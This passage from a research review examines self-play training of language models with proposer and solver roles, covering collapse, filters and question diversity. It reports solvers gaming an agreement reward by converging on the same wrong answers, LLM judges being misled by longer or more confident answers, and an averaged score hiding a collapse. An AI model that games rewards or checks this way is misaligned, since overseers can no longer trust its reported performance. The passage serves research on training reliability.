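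| Filter | Solver's answers compared with | Proposer's difficulty measured against | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | One another | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | One another | Proposer's claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Proposer's claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
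| Off | One another | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | One another | Proposer's claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, the solver learned almost as much from agreement among attempts as from the true outputs. A likely reason is that a valid program has only one right answer, so correct attempts match while mistakes tend to differ. Without the filter, every version failed in Python.

The failures had two causes. A solver rewarded for agreement gets the full reward whenever all 16 of its attempts give the same answer, just as two players in the lever game score by pulling the same lever. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers matched almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the training data filled up with programs that had no stable output, for instance because Python ordered a set differently each time. The toy language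 rules out such programs, and there these solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy. The claim that no reward can prevent collapse without a filter therefore holds for Python but not for the toy language.

The filter is also an outside check, because it runs the code. The experiment shows that it can be enough to check that each question has a definite answer, without checking the solver's answers, but it doesn't show that a model can do without outside checks altogether.

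When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own attempts, accuracy in Python collapsed sooner if the proposer measured difficulty against the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They explain that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts can most easily converge on one answer. Since the solver isn't rewarded for being correct, its attempts converge on a wrong answer.

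This explanation needs more support. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, which seems to suggest the opposite. In the toy language, the proposer with access to the truth ended with the better solver (0.38 versus 0.18). The main evidence for the paradox is therefore how quickly two Python runs failed.

In the version where neither role's reward used the true output, the researchers also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the filter. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. An average that included other kinds of test was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the collapse.

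A strict filter keeps training stable but can let through too few new tasks for the solver to keep improving. Late in the run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored tasks.

### When the questions become alike

The proposer's questions can also become more alike in meaning while their wording stays varied. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments with R-Zero, most of this change happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat, but measures based on meaning showed the proposer reusing a small set of question types.

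*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of repetition that R-Zero's repetition penalty misses. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same equations. As training went on, the penalty fell while both kinds of repetition increased.

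One remedy measures how similar questions are by translating each into a short program that would solve it, then comparing the programs. It penalises new questions that resemble those from any earlier round and mixes some old questions back into the solver's training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero.

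Dineen and colleagues tried a simpler method called vocabulary dropout. For each batch, they banned a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's words and word fragments so that it couldn't keep repeating the same phrases. Banning 25% raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter solver from 39.4% to 43.8%. For a 4-billion-parameter solver, banning 15% raised the score by 1 point, but banning 25% lowered it by almost 2.

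Better scores inside the loop could have come from other changes, so they also tested the questions separately. They kept only questions whose answers a stronger model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 41.3% with the more varied questions and 38.2% with the ordinary ones, which is fairly direct evidence that better questions caused some of the gain. But the more varied questions didn't fix the labels, and in every version the share of the proposer's answers that were correct fell, from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last.

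A fixed outside standard can help with variety as well as with correctness. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning. The proposer earns more for a question in a group it has rarely visited:

$$r(q)=g(p)\,\big(1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\big)$$

Here *g*(*p*) is the reward for suitable difficulty, *n*<sub>c</sub> is the recent number of questions in the group and *n̄* is the average over all groups. The reward is multiplied by about 2.8 for a question from a group visited at the average rate, and by about 1.2 for one from a group visited three times as often. The method beat five others on six of seven tests. The 128 groups are a partial reference distribution because they don't change with the model, but they specify only topics, not which problems the model should be able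 to solve.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey of this kind of training, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) also found that models ask a wider range of questions when given human examples. They estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set of 1,000 contained. Without examples, the best result was 12, from DeepSeek-V4. Drawing on a whole set of human-written instructions raised this to 29.

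The survey also reports that improvement slows. Two mathematics models that trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves gained 3.2 and 5.3 points in three rounds, and little or nothing after that. Most research has focused on tasks such as code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. For other tasks, researchers usually use a second model as a judge, but such judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues gave judge models pairs of answers in which the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time, and 75% when it had explicit marking criteria.

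Documents can also serve as an outside check. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a proposer and a solver that both use a search engine and train without human-written questions or answers.

### Practising for one hard problem

Narrow practice can help when the developer knows exactly which task the model will face. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model one hard programming problem and no way to check its solutions. The proposer wrote related practice problems, each with its own reference program and tests, and the solver trained on them before attempting the original problem.

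One target problem was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers that included it. A practice problem covered a step towards the solution, finding the largest whole number that divides at least *K* numbers in the list. Running the reference programs in Python gave the correct outputs for the practice problems, so they had an outside check that the target problem lacked.

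The method raised the average share of correct solutions, over eight attempts per problem, by 35 percentage points. It did better than the alternatives regardless of how reliable the checker for the target problem was, and its lead was largest when the checker was weak. It failed when the original model almost never found the right answer. The model had also solved every test problem at least once in 512 attempts, so the result shows that self-play can make a rare success common, but not that it can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at all.

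### How far the lessons from games apply

Direct evidence shows that some findings about games also hold for language models. Proposers return to familiar kinds of problem, as game-playing programs return to familiar positions, and exact checks improve the training data in both. The leaky filter shows that a good average can hide a complete failure on one kind of task.

Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for a problem that the solver always fails, even if Python confirms that the problem has an answer. Learnability likewise gives a score of zero to game levels that the player always fails. A proposer trained this way is therefore not directly rewarded for finding the solver's most persistent weaknesses, although training on easier problems may gradually enable the solver to overcome them.

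The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent doesn't apply to proposers and solvers, because one side's gain isn't the other's loss. In R-Zero, both can earn a high reward from a question even when the solver's most common answer is wrong. The games in SPIRAL are zero-sum, so the guarantee could apply to how a model plays them, but not to its answers to mathematics problems.

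The comparison with the ring attack on KataGo is so far an analogy. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen program, whereas the studies of language models described here mostly measured average scores on fixed tests. Most of the models were also small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer. For a closer test, researchers could freeze a trained solver and reward a new proposer for valid Python tasks that the solver always gets wrong. Some of those tasks would be hard only because they need very long calculations. To find real blind spots, researchers could keep only the tasks that a weaker model solves, much as Wang and colleagues looked for an attack that beats KataGo but loses to a novice.
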